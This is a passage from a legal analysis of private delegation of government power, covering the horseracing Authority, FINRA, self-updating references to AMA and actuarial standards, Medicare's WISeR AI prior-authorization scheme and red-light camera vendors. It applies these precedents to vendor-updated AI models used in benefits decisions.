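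The Sixth Circuit answered that the FTC could fill these gaps by making rules. The agency could limit searches and subpoenas, give suspects more procedural rights, or require the Authority to get permission before starting any enforcement action. In its 2023 decision, the court had said that the FTC "could subordinate every aspect of the Authority's enforcement" in this way, and that this possibility was enough to defeat a facial challenge.

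Duncan thought such rules would rewrite the statute. Congress divided enforcement among the FTC, the Authority and the Authority's contractor, and an agency cannot change that division by regulation. Congress also gave the FTC the decision where it wanted to, as with certain deceptive practices in selling horses, for which the Authority may only recommend that the FTC act. Rules on how to conduct a search would still leave a private body conducting it.

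This is in some tension with the other half of the ruling, where the FTC's unused power to delay a rule was one reason the court upheld the Authority's rulemaking. The Act explains part of the difference, because it requires the Authority to submit proposed rules in the manner the FTC prescribes but gives the power to sue to the Authority outright. The distinction is less convincing for investigations, because the Act also requires the Authority to write its investigation and hearing procedures as rules, which the FTC can modify.

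The two courts also disagreed about what a facial challenge requires. A challenger must normally show that the law would be invalid in every circumstance. The Sixth Circuit considered one properly reviewed sanction enough to defeat the claim, but the Fifth Circuit thought the defect was that Congress had given the power to a private entity, which was equally true in every case.

The Fifth Circuit has the stronger argument about lawsuits, but it probably went too far in striking down all enforcement at once. If an FTC judge suspended a fine immediately and decided the case afresh before anyone paid, the result would be much like prior approval, although the investigation would still have come before the FTC's review.

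### The comparison with FINRA

The Authority defended itself by pointing to FINRA, which also investigates and punishes members of its own industry. Courts have upheld FINRA's role many times. Duncan replied that those cases concerned FINRA's rules or other questions, and that none addressed a private nondelegation challenge to executive power.

Duncan also found that the SEC has much more control over FINRA's enforcement than the FTC has over the Authority's. The SEC can investigate the same violations itself, issue its own subpoenas and go to court. It can also take away FINRA's power to enforce its rules, remove its directors for cause, or withdraw its recognition. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority, and only the Authority's own board can remove its directors. Duncan expressly left open whether FINRA itself is constitutional.

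These powers resemble a customer's powers over a supplier. An agency that can dismiss its vendor, or do the vendor's work itself, has some control without reviewing individual decisions. But this control is blunt, and the D.C. Circuit has held that even the SEC's powers were probably insufficient for one severe penalty.

*Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024) arose from FINRA's fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm it accused of violating an earlier order. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and would in practice have closed the business, because firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to belong to FINRA. The court held that Alpine was likely to win its claim that expulsion before SEC review violated the private nondelegation doctrine. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the order or the time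 for seeking review had run out.

The ruling was narrow and preliminary. It let FINRA's proceeding continue because Alpine had not shown that the hearing itself would cause the irreparable harm needed for an injunction. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding altogether. The majority did not decide whether later review is enough when FINRA imposes a fine, which the SEC can order it to refund.

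*Alpine* suggests a middle position between the Fifth and Sixth Circuits. The need for prior approval would depend on whether a later reversal can repair the damage. In the benefits agency's case, a court might then treat a demand to repay a small overpayment differently from the loss of a claimant's only income.

### Where the litigation stands

The Supreme Court has intervened in the horseracing cases without deciding them. In October 2024 it suspended an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling against the enforcement provisions (SCOTUSblog, *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*, 2024). In June 2025 it vacated that ruling and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. It gave the Sixth Circuit the same instruction, and both courts reached the same results as before.

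The Eighth Circuit had sided with the Sixth in 2024, with Judge Raymond Gruender dissenting in part. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment too, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by 11 June 2026.

The State of Oklahoma's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the federal government has asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) describes the Authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC, a description the Fifth Circuit rejected with respect to enforcement. The petitions were pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

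The table sets out the control that the government kept in each scheme.

| Scheme | What the outside body did | Control the government kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing of telephone networks | State commissions decided which parts competitors could lease | The FCC would step in after nine months of inaction and might answer complaints | D.C. Circuit struck it down in 2004, because Congress had not authorised the transfer |
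| Telephone subsidy fund | A private company projected revenues and expenses | The FCC appointed the board, approved the budget, could revise the figures and set the charge itself | Supreme Court upheld it in 2025 |
| Racing rules, original Act | The Authority wrote the rules | The FTC checked only for consistency | Fifth Circuit struck it down in 2022 |
| Racing rules, amended Act | The Authority wrote the rules | The FTC could change them on policy grounds | Fifth and Sixth Circuits upheld it |
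| Racing investigations and penalties | The Authority investigated, fined and suspended people | FTC review afterwards, with a stay only if an official granted one | Sixth Circuit upheld it on its face in 2025; Fifth Circuit struck it down in 2026 |
| Racing lawsuits | The Authority sued for court orders | None in the Act; the courts disagree about whether the FTC could require permission by rule | Same split |
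| Expulsion of brokers | FINRA could expel a firm at once | SEC review afterwards, plus broad powers over FINRA | D.C. Circuit blocked expulsion before SEC review in 2024, in a preliminary ruling |
| False Claims Act suits | Private people sued over fraud against the government | The government could take over, veto a settlement or seek dismissal | Fifth Circuit upheld it in 2001 |

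## May a government bind itself to a private standard that keeps changing?

Private bodies write many of the technical documents that American law relies on, including electrical codes, accounting principles and medical manuals. A legislature or agency can adopt such a document in two ways. In static incorporation, it adopts one existing edition, such as the 2011 National Electrical Code, and later editions have no legal effect until the government adopts them too. In dynamic incorporation, it adopts the document together with whatever changes its author makes later, for example by requiring wiring to meet the latest National Electrical Code.

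Dynamic incorporation is the closest parallel in older case law to a vendor's software update, because both let a private organisation change how the government treats people without any official deciding on the change. The leading cases are about medical manuals and actuaries, so they apply to software only by analogy.

### A knee injury in Pennsylvania

Mary Ann Protz injured her knee at work in 2007, and her employer, the Derry Area School District, began paying her total disability benefits. Pennsylvania law let employers demand a medical examination to measure a worker's permanent impairment. The doctor had to use "the most recent edition" of the *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, published by the American Medical Association (AMA), a private body. Workers rated at 50% or more kept total disability benefits, while those rated lower moved to partial disability benefits,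 which ended after 500 weeks.

When the legislature passed this law in 1996, the fourth edition was the most recent. The AMA published a fifth in 2001 and a sixth in 2008. In 2011 a doctor used the sixth to give Protz a 10% rating, and a workers' compensation judge moved her to partial disability.

In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the law violated the state constitution, which gives legislative power to the General Assembly. Justice David Wecht explained that the legislature may let others carry out a law if it makes the basic policy choices itself and provides adequate standards to guide them. The legislature had given the AMA no standards. The AMA could write a formula that put nearly every worker above 50%, or nearly every worker below it. It could revise the *Guides* every ten years or every ten weeks, and each edition would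 have the force of law as soon as it came out. The AMA did not have to hold hearings, accept comments or explain its methods.

The school district replied that a doctor licensed in Pennsylvania carried out each examination. Wecht did not think this helped, because the doctor had to follow the *Guides* and so could not restrain the AMA. The district also argued that the legislature had made a policy choice to use current medical knowledge. Wecht called this a tautology, since any legislature that gives its power away has chosen to do so. He also doubted that the *Guides* contained only medical knowledge. Rating schemes depend partly on value judgements, such as how much a bad knee reduces a person's overall capacity.

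The court found the defect in the grant of power itself, however well the AMA used it. It did not ask what rating the fourth edition would have given Protz, and it had no reason to think that the AMA had acted unreasonably. Wecht was concerned that private bodies are not accountable to voters, but he left open whether a legislature may ever delegate to one. This law would have failed even if the AMA had been a government body.

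A lower court had tried to save the law by ordering use of the fourth edition. Wecht agreed that a legislature may adopt an existing standard, but "most recent edition" could not mean the fourth, because other parts of the same Act named the fourth expressly. Without the reference to the *Guides*, the rest of the section made no sense, so the court struck down the whole section.

Chief Justice Saylor (2017) agreed with the core of this reasoning, "at least" where no legislature or agency reviews the new editions. An agency that examined every new version of a model before using it could cite this qualification to argue that *Protz* does not apply. Baer (2017) dissented and would have upheld the law.

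Workers began to win back benefits. Judge Cohn Jubelirer (2018) reversed a cut in one man's benefits because the cut depended on a rating under the sixth edition. But LexisNexis' *Pennsylvania* (2020) reports that a woman who had received her last payment more than three years earlier could not reopen her case.

The legislature passed a replacement in October 2018. It specifies the sixth edition, the same one the doctor had used for Protz, and lowers the threshold from 50% to 35%. A worker with a rating of 10% would still fall well short. But elected representatives have now chosen that edition, and a seventh would have no effect in Pennsylvania unless they adopted it.

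### States that upheld the same book

New Mexico's law also required doctors to use the "most recent edition" of the *Guides*. Virginia Madrid, a nurse, hurt her back when a falling patient dragged her to the floor. She still had constant pain, but her rating was 0%, so she received no permanent disability benefits. In *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996), Chief Justice Baca upheld the law and found that it delegated no legislative power.

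One of Baca's reasons was that the AMA writes the *Guides* for a separate purpose, to help doctors everywhere measure impairment, and would do so even if New Mexico had no such law. Baca also pointed to the AMA's expertise and to the difficulty a small state would have in writing its own manual. The *Guides* left doctors some discretion, and a worker's rating alone determined the benefit only if the worker had gone back to a job at the same pay or better. For other workers, the formula also included age, education and remaining physical capacity.

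That last point is a real difference from Pennsylvania, where the 50% line decided which benefit a worker received. But the two courts also disagreed on principle. Baca treated the AMA's independence as a reason to trust it, whereas Wecht thought it made the AMA harder to control, since most states use the *Guides* and the AMA was unlikely to take orders from any one of them. Independence reduces the risk that the author will slant the standard to affect a particular group of claimants, but it doesn't help a claimant who wants to hold someone responsible for a change.

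In 2011, the Arizona Supreme Court took the same position as New Mexico. An Arizona administrative rule required doctors to use the "most recent edition". The court held that this phrase meant the latest edition at the time of the rating, and that the rule was not an improper delegation.

Claims Journal (2021) contrasts *Protz* with a Kansas case, *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service*, but the two raised different constitutional questions. The Kansas Court of Appeals recounts that the legislature itself replaced the AMA's fourth edition with its sixth in 2013, for injuries from 2015 onwards. Howard Johnson injured his neck in 2015 and received a rating of 6%. According to Midpage's *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service* (2021), he argued that the sixth edition's ratings were so low that they denied injured workers the adequate remedy guaranteed by the Kansas constitution. He objected to the content of a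 fixed edition, which nobody had given the AMA power to change.

An appeals court agreed with Johnson in 2018, but the Kansas Supreme Court reversed in January 2021. WorkCompWriter's *Kansas Supreme Court Says Use of 6th Edition of AMA Guides is Constitutional* (2021) reports that the court read the sixth edition as a "guideline" and not a "mandate". Following that reading, the Kansas courts have since sent back the rating of a worker, Garcia, because the medical opinion behind it appeared to rely only on the sixth edition rather than on all the competent medical evidence.

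An agency that insists on a fixed version of a model would therefore avoid Protz's complaint but could still face one like Johnson's. If a court treated the model's output as a guideline, an official who considered only that output would have the same problem as Garcia's doctor.

### Actuaries and Medicaid

The main federal case concerns Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that the states and the federal government fund together. Most states pay private insurers a monthly premium for each patient, and the federal government reimburses part of it only if the premiums are "actuarially sound". In 2002 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation requiring an actuary to certify the premiums, following the practice standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, a private organisation. The regulation did not specify which edition of the standards the actuary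 had to follow.

In 2010 Congress imposed a new tax on health insurers but exempted governments. In 2015 the Board published a standard that required a sound premium to cover an insurer's taxes. The states then had to reimburse their insurers for a tax from which the states were exempt. Texas and five other states sued, and a trial court awarded them more than $479 million.

Writing for a Fifth Circuit panel in *Texas v. Rettig*, Judge Haynes (2021) reversed that judgment. She held that HHS had not delegated any power. She reasoned that an agency may make its approval depend on an outsider's finding if the finding is reasonably connected to the agency's own decision, and that actuaries have expertise in actuarial soundness. HHS could also have written the Board's standards into its own regulations. She held that even if HHS had delegated power, the delegation was lawful because the Board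 was subordinate to HHS, which had "reviewed and accepted" its standards and kept the final say over every contract.

A state sent a contract to an HHS regional office for review. HHS's own actuaries then checked the assumptions, data and methods behind the premiums, and wrote a memo if they found them sound. A second HHS office reviewed the certification and the memo before approving the contract.

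That process reviews each premium carefully, but it does not review the Board's standards. Judge James Ho raised this objection in his dissent in *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), when the full Fifth Circuit voted 11 to 5 against rehearing the case. He argued that HHS had made a single decision in 2002 to accept whatever the Board might write later. If HHS disliked a new standard, it could only amend or repeal its own regulation. HHS also never saw the premiums that actuaries refused to certify, because its review began only after certification. Judge Duncan, who wrote the 2026 horseracing opinion, joined the dissent.

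Ho was right about the standards, because Haynes's evidence that HHS had accepted them was the 2002 rulemaking, 13 years before the Board published the standard in dispute. Haynes's stronger argument was that the 2015 standard created no new obligation, since HHS's actuaries said they had always required premiums to cover all reasonable costs, including taxes. If so, the court upheld a self-updating reference when the update had changed nothing, and *Rettig* is weak support for automatically adopting a vendor's update that changes a great deal.

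The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2022. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, wrote in *Texas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2022) that a private group had made "essentially a legislative determination" that cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars. He reluctantly agreed to turn the case down because Congress had since repealed the tax and the government argued that the states had sued too late. But he wanted the Court to take a suitable case if the Board's decisions had any future effect.

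*Consumers' Research* does not resolve this disagreement, because the FCC checked the company's figures before they affected anyone. The Board does not send its new standards to HHS for approval, although HHS still approves each contract.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between *Protz* and *Rettig* comes from the difference between state and federal law. Wecht, who wrote *Protz*, and his law clerk McIntyre (2023) attribute Pennsylvania's unusually busy record of delegation cases to coincidence rather than a difference in doctrine. But the Texas Supreme Court observed in 1997 that state courts had long been more willing than federal courts to strike down laws for improper delegation.

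### How federal agencies normally adopt private standards

Haynes warned that a ruling for the states would endanger more than a thousand federal regulations that rely on private standards. Ho answered that agencies normally adopt fixed editions, and the government's publishing rules support him. Part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits incorporation by reference to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, and excludes future revisions. The agency must give the document's title, date and edition in its rule, and must publish notice of any change to an incorporated document.

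The drawback of this system is that regulations can lag behind new editions of the standards they incorporate. Ho's example is a regulation on power sources that incorporated the 2011 edition of the National Electrical Code but not the 2014 edition.

Part 51 covers publications that agencies incorporate into regulations, so it does not apply to software that they buy, such as a vendor's model. It is also not an interpretation of the Constitution. Still, it shows that the federal government can use private expertise on a large scale while approving each edition of a publication separately.

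### The Texas test

Texas has the most detailed test for private delegations. In 1993 its legislature authorised a private foundation of cotton growers to fight the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton. The foundation could charge growers for the programme, enter their land and have a grower's crop destroyed if the grower did not pay. Within 21 months, growers in one region voted to end the programme, but they still had to repay more than $9 million of debt that the foundation had run up there.

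In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court set out eight factors for judging a delegation and struck the law down. A delegation need not satisfy all eight.

| Factor | How it applied to the foundation |
|---|---|
| Can a state agency or another branch of state government meaningfully review the private body's actions? | Against: no state official could review the charges, spending or debt |
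| Do the people affected have adequate representation? | In favour: growers voted on whether to join and what to pay |
| Does the body only make rules, or does it also apply them to individuals? | Against: it collected money from individual growers and entered their land |
| Does it have a financial or personal interest that may conflict with its public role? | Against: the board members grew cotton |
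| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | Not counted: the court could have removed this power separately |
| Is the power narrow in duration, extent and subject? | Inconclusive: it covered cotton pests only, but had no limit on cost or time |
| Does the body have special qualifications? | Against, but excused because the growers had a vote |
| Did the legislature provide sufficient standards? | Against: it gave no guidance on charges or debt |

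A court would first decide whether there is a delegation. In *KP-0133*, Texas Attorney General Paxton describes this step as deciding whether the private body sets public policy, fills in the details of the law, makes rules or determines when a law applies. A state agency would argue here that its vendor only gives advice.

If the agency lost that argument, the vendor would have some advantages over the cotton growers. It has technical expertise, and because its fee is flat, it has no direct financial interest in the outcome of a claim. But its model applies a rule to individual claimants, who have no vote on updates. The result would depend largely on how closely the state reviewed the updates and how precisely the law defined eligibility.

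The Texas court was not hostile to dynamic incorporation in general. It noted that some states had adopted future versions of the National Electrical Code, and cited the code as an example of private standards that had brought "immense benefit to the public". *Delegations to Private Entities*, a study of later cases under the test, finds that early fears about the test were probably overstated and that the legislature quickly amended the law so that the cotton programme could continue.

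### Is a vendor update like a new edition?

At the hypothetical benefits agency, the vendor's update raised denials although the law stayed the same. A new edition of the *Guides* could affect injured workers in much the same way. The agency's claimants may be even worse off than Protz was, because the AMA numbered and published its editions, so a worker's lawyer could compare them, whereas a vendor can change a hosted model without telling anyone. Wecht's extreme case, a new version every ten weeks, would be ordinary for software.

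An update to a hosted model can also be harder to undo than a new edition of a book. The lower court in *Protz* could order a return to the fourth edition because copies still existed. If a provider had withdrawn a hosted model, as happened with most of the models in Facchini's audit, a court could not send an agency back to it.

The analogy is also imperfect because Pennsylvania's doctors were legally bound to use the *Guides*, whereas an official may be free to ignore a score. Courts have relied on this difference. Baca cited a Maryland ruling that upheld a reference to a changing private list because the list was only advisory, and the Kansas Supreme Court upheld the use of the sixth edition on the same ground. But if the agency's manual requires officials to deny every claim that the model marks, the score is binding too, and each update to the model changes what the manual requires.

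Vendors will also argue that most updates are technical repairs, much as the school district argued about the *Guides*. Wecht's answer to the district applies to software as well. Deciding how much evidence is "sufficient" is a value judgement, even when an engineer makes it while fixing something else.

Another difference is that an agency may be able to refuse a new version, whereas Pennsylvania's doctors could not refuse a new edition. How much this helps depends on what refusal involves. Ho quoted a Second Circuit decision under which an agency gives up its final reviewing authority if it keeps only "the extreme remedy" of ending the arrangement. An agency that must either accept every update or cancel the contract is in that position. If an agency can instead keep the old version running while it tests the new one, and then choose between them, the arrangement is much closer to static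 incorporation.

Finally, in *Protz* a legislature gave away its own power, while an agency usually obtains an AI model by contract. *Rettig* is therefore the closer precedent for a federal agency, since HHS brought in the Board on its own initiative. Ho thought this made the transfer worse, because Congress had never approved it.

A company that replaces its general-purpose language model does so for customers worldwide, most of whom have nothing to do with benefits. Under Baca, that independent purpose would count in the agency's favour in New Mexico, but in Pennsylvania it would mean that the company was even less likely than the AMA to answer to the state. Baca's reasoning would not protect a threshold that the vendor adjusts for one agency, because such a threshold has no independent purpose.

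The analogy fits some updates much better than others, and an agency can partly measure this by running the same old claims through both versions. In the version of the example where 5,000 claims are newly marked for denial and 2,000 newly cleared, the denial rate rises by only three percentage points, but

changed recommendations = 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000, or 7% of all claims.

With a language model, the agency should first run the old version twice, because the model may not give the same answer to the same file every time.

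Lowering the threshold changes the rule for deciding claims, as a new edition of a private standard can. So does an instruction to count missing documents against the claimant. Retraining on an unusually strict year of decisions also changes the rule, but less visibly. A new base model should be treated as the same kind of change unless testing shows that it gives the same answers.

A security patch or a faster server that leaves every answer unchanged is more like a reprint. Some repairs do change answers without changing the rule. If the program had been reading monthly income as weekly income, correcting the error would change many decisions, but only to match the income limit the government had already set. The agency can confirm this because the limit is written down. It can't confirm a vendor's claim to have fixed a language model that was too lenient about medical evidence unless it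 had already decided how lenient the model should be.

An update can also follow a public act, as when the agency revises its manual and the vendor loads the new text into the model's search step. The update may change outcomes for thousands of claimants, but the vendor is only carrying out a change that officials made.

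## Must a public officer decide each individual case?

A changed standard can affect thousands of claimants, but each claimant who sues usually challenges a single decision. Private firms have helped make such decisions for decades, and courts have had to decide how much of the work a public officer must do personally.

### Medicare hearings before insurers' officers

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people who are disabled or at least 65, has long relied on private insurers to handle its bills. In 1980 they processed 158 million claims under Part B, which covers doctors' services. The insurer decided whether a treatment was medically necessary and whether the charge was reasonable. A patient who disagreed could have a different employee of the insurer review the papers and, if at least $100 was at stake, could then ask for an oral hearing. The insurer chose the hearing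 officer, and the law provided no further appeal.

Three patients who had lost their hearings sued. One of them, William McClure, had claimed the cost of an air ambulance. The hearing officer agreed that he had needed it but allowed only part of the cost, reasoning that it could have taken him to a hospital closer to home. A trial court ruled for the patients. It noted that hearing officers earned money only when an insurer called on them, and that five of the seven who had heard cases for Blue Shield of California were its current or former employees.

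In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Lewis Powell presumed that hearing officers are unbiased, though a claimant can rebut that presumption by showing a conflict of interest. The officers' ties to the insurers mattered only if the insurers had something to gain, and Powell found no evidence that they did. The insurers paid claims from a federal fund, so a denial saved them nothing. The government covered their administrative costs and paid the hearing officers' salaries. The patients had no proof for their suggestion that officers might side with the insurers out of loyalty.

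The trial court had also applied the usual test for how much procedure the Constitution requires. A court weighs the person's interest, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Powell assumed that the patients' interest was considerable and that hearings before government judges would not cost too much. The patients lost because they had not shown that such hearings would be more accurate. The record described nine of the insurers' officers, two of whom were retired administrative law judges.

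The record also showed that insurers changed, at least in part, 51% to 57% of the decisions that patients asked them to review, and that hearing officers changed 42% to 51% of those that reached them. Many initial decisions must have been wrong, but the officers were clearly willing to overrule the companies that had appointed them.

*McClure* is strong authority that due process does not require a public employee to decide each claim, even at the final stage. But the Court did not consider the private nondelegation doctrine, and Congress had expressly authorised the insurers' role. Medicare has since replaced this appeals system (Ballotpedia, *Schweiker v. McClure*).

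### Companies that keep a share of the savings

Medicare is now testing a scheme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in which the reviewer does have a financial stake. Since January 2026, private technology companies have used AI to review more than a dozen treatments, including steroid injections for pain and several kinds of nerve stimulator, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The scheme is due to run until the end of 2031.

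The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, estimates that a quarter of American health spending is wasted. It also cites an earlier trial in which ambulance companies had to seek permission for regular, non-emergency journeys. Spending fell, and the evaluators found no increase in hospital admissions or deaths.

Under CMS's notice *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), a doctor can ask the company before treatment whether Medicare is likely to pay, a process called prior authorization. No public official makes this decision. If the company refuses and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare's regional claims contractor, itself a private insurer, will deny the bill. The doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill before payment and the contractor follows the company's decision.

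The contractor therefore issues a denial that the company has decided on. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, concluded that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the companies.

The companies' AI may approve a request on its own, but CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. It also requires each company to have its own dedicated clinicians, so the clinician who confirms a refusal is not a public officer and works for a firm that can earn money from the refusal.

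The company receives a percentage of the money that Medicare saves:

payment = company's share × refusals that never led to a paid claim × average past payment × (1 − past denial rate).

The last term removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. Suppose a company's share is 10%, it refuses 1,000 requests for a treatment that usually costs $4,000, and Medicare used to deny 3% of such claims. The company would earn $388,000, or $388 for each refusal. (All these figures are invented except the 3%, which CMS uses as an example.)

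CMS has tried to limit the incentive to refuse too many requests. It audits decisions and cuts the payment of a company that scores badly on quality. Repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days count once, and the company loses its payment if it later approves the request or someone wins an appeal. But if the doctor gives up, the company keeps the money unless an audit finds a problem.

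Nobody can appeal the company's refusal itself, so the appeal is less useful than it looks. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. To get a formal appeal, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay, provide the treatment, submit the bill and have the contractor deny it. A patient who can't risk the cost may never reach the appeal stage.

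The first appeal goes to the contractor that denied the bill. Under Medicare's general rules, a second contractor reviews the case next, and a federal administrative law judge can then hear it if enough money is at stake. That judge may be the first public official to consider the patient's case.

### Is the WISeR scheme lawful?

The result in *McClure* depended on the insurers' lack of a financial interest, so a patient in the WISeR states has an argument that McClure lacked. The government could reply that the company makes only the first decision and that independent people hear the later appeals. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about a judge in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), where a mayor tried traffic cases in a village that depended on the fines. It held that the chance of a fresh trial elsewhere did not cure the mayor's conflict of interest. But in *Marshall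 v. Jerrico* (1980) the Court was more lenient towards officials who bring cases than towards those who judge them.

A WISeR company seems closer to a judge, because it applies coverage rules to a patient's records and its refusal stands unless someone gets it changed. But it holds no hearing, and a court might compare it to an ordinary claims examiner. Performance pay is also not new to Medicare. GAO points out that other contractors earn a share of the overpayments they recover, although they examine only bills that Medicare has already paid.

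It is harder to predict whether the private nondelegation argument would succeed. The companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, and CMS can audit them, withhold their pay or remove them from the scheme. But no CMS official approves a refusal before it takes effect. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagreed about a similar arrangement in the horseracing cases, and the WISeR states include Texas, in the Fifth Circuit, and Ohio, in the Sixth. Refusing to pay a bill is different from fining someone, so even the Fifth Circuit might not extend its ruling this far.

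CMS's own authority is also in question. Congress lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services waive parts of Medicare law when necessary to test a new way of paying for care. In the notice, CMS waived anything in two Medicare provisions that might "restrict what entity performs said prior authorization". Under the D.C. Circuit's 2004 telephone decision, CMS would need positive evidence that Congress allowed it to give the work to outsiders. A general power to waive obstacles is weaker evidence than the statute in *McClure*, which named private insurers and described their job.

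No court appears to have decided any of these questions. In May 2026, GAO decided a separate question, finding that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before the scheme began. GAO rejected the Department of Health and Human Services' view that the notice was only guidance.

Congress has not stopped the scheme. In July the Senate voted 50–46 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal it, as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In June a House committee had approved a ban on funding the scheme, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that Congress passed instead leaves the scheme running and expires on 11 December 2026.

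The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March to obtain records about the scheme. According to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the first batch shows widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. A second batch, released in October, includes CMS's letters to four of the six companies.

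On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, when the limit was three. It told Virtix Health in Washington that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer in Ohio because its online portal was late. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

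The letters show that CMS was watching the companies and was prepared to use its powers over them, which supports the view that the companies were subordinate to it. But CMS was supervising each company's general performance, not deciding whether a particular patient should have an injection.

### What the officer saw in Florida

Two Florida cities hired the same company, American Traffic Solutions, to run their red-light cameras, and the courts reached opposite results. State law allowed a city's "agent" to review the pictures but let only a police officer or trained traffic officer issue a citation. It also forbids cities to pay a camera company by the number of violations it detects, so the company lacked the kind of financial stake that the WISeR companies have.

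In Hollywood, the company looked at the pictures first and sent the city only those it thought showed a violation. An officer looked at these and clicked "Accept". The company's computer then printed and mailed a notice to the car's owner. If the owner did not respond, the computer produced a citation that the officer never saw, with the officer's signature and badge number on it, and sent a copy to the court.

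In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a driver's citation. Judge Klingensmith wrote that the officer "merely acquiesces" in the vendor's decision. This somewhat understates her role, because the trial court had found that she viewed the video and concluded that the driver had broken the law. Klingensmith's stronger point was that the vendor had "unfettered discretion" over which pictures she saw. The contract required the vendor to judge whether each picture could prove a violation and to discard those that could not.

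In Aventura, the city gave the vendor written guidelines. One defined where an intersection begins, which determines whether a car entered it before the light turned red. The vendor offered four possible lines, and the city chose the painted stop line. The city settled most of the other guidelines the same way, so the vendor had considerable influence over the rules even though it did not choose them. If the vendor had any doubt about a picture, or if the guidelines did not cover the situation, it had to send the picture to the police.

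Each month the company sent about 5,000 pictures to the police and set about 3,000 aside. It recorded a reason for each one it set aside, and a police sergeant checked those reports from time to time. The officers logged in under their own names and looked at the photographs, the video and the other data. They approved only 65% to 70% of the possible violations they reviewed and rejected the rest, at least 1,500 a month. To approve one, an officer clicked "accept", as in Hollywood, and the company's system printed and mailed the notice.

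Luis Torres Jimenez received a citation for turning right on red where a sign forbade it. He did not deny the violation but argued that the vendor had too much power. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2016 in *State ex rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez*. The court considered the vendor's sorting clerical and noted that an identified officer had conducted a full professional review and taken responsibility for the decision.

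When the case reached the Florida Supreme Court as *Luis Torres Jimenez v. State of Florida* (2018), Jimenez no longer argued that the city had unlawfully delegated police power, so the court mainly decided what "review" meant in the statute. Justice Barbara Pariente held that a vendor may sort images under the city's written guidelines if a trained officer then decides whether to issue a citation. The court disapproved *Arem*.

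It is unclear whether Florida law requires the guidelines. WGCU News (2018) reported that Justice Charles Canady and two colleagues thought a city could let a vendor screen images "in any way the local government sees fit" as long as the vendor did not issue citations. A fourth justice, R. Fred Lewis, agreed only with the result. So at most three of the seven justices could have thought the guidelines necessary.

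The ruling is therefore narrower than it looks and offers little guidance on the Constitution. But the facts that persuaded the Third District, including the officers' rejection rate, would also help an agency that uses AI. The U.S. Supreme Court later declined to count rejections in *Consumers' Research*, but in Florida the rate helped show that the officers were not rubber-stamping.

Aventura's vendor could also do drivers little harm by sorting pictures badly. If it wrongly set a picture aside, a driver escaped a citation, and if it wrongly sent one on, an officer could reject it. The invented benefits agency has a similar safeguard because its official sees every denial. An agency would lose that safeguard if it used a model to choose which applications an official would review and let the others lapse, because no official would have seen the files of the people who lost out.

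The guidelines were also easy to check. A police sergeant could see whether a tyre had crossed a painted line when the light changed. An agency that relied on *Jimenez* would need to define terms like "insufficient" medical evidence almost as precisely.

### Lawyers paid by results

Governments also hire private lawyers to sue on their behalf, sometimes for a fee that depends on winning. The California Supreme Court has twice considered whether control by public lawyers can make up for the private lawyer's financial interest.

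In *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court* (1985), the city of Corona had hired James Clancy to sue an adult bookstore as a public nuisance. He would receive only half his hourly rate if the city lost. The court removed him from the case. It reasoned that a lawyer who brings such a case for the government must weigh the public interest fairly, much like a criminal prosecutor, and may have to advise the government to drop it. Clancy would have lost money by giving that advice. The bookstore's owner did not have to prove that the fee had affected Clancy's conduct.

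Read broadly, *Clancy* would have barred any private lawyer with a stake in the outcome from bringing a nuisance case for the government. A group of California counties and cities later sued companies that had made lead paint, and hired private law firms for a percentage of whatever they recovered. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), the court allowed this. The companies no longer sold lead paint, so the case could not close a business or restrict anyone's speech, as the case against the bookstore could have done. The court was satisfied that public lawyers with no stake in the fee could keep the prosecution neutral, provided they were really in charge. It required the fee agreements to guarantee that:

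- the government's own lawyers keep complete control over the conduct of the case;
- they can veto any decision by the private lawyers;
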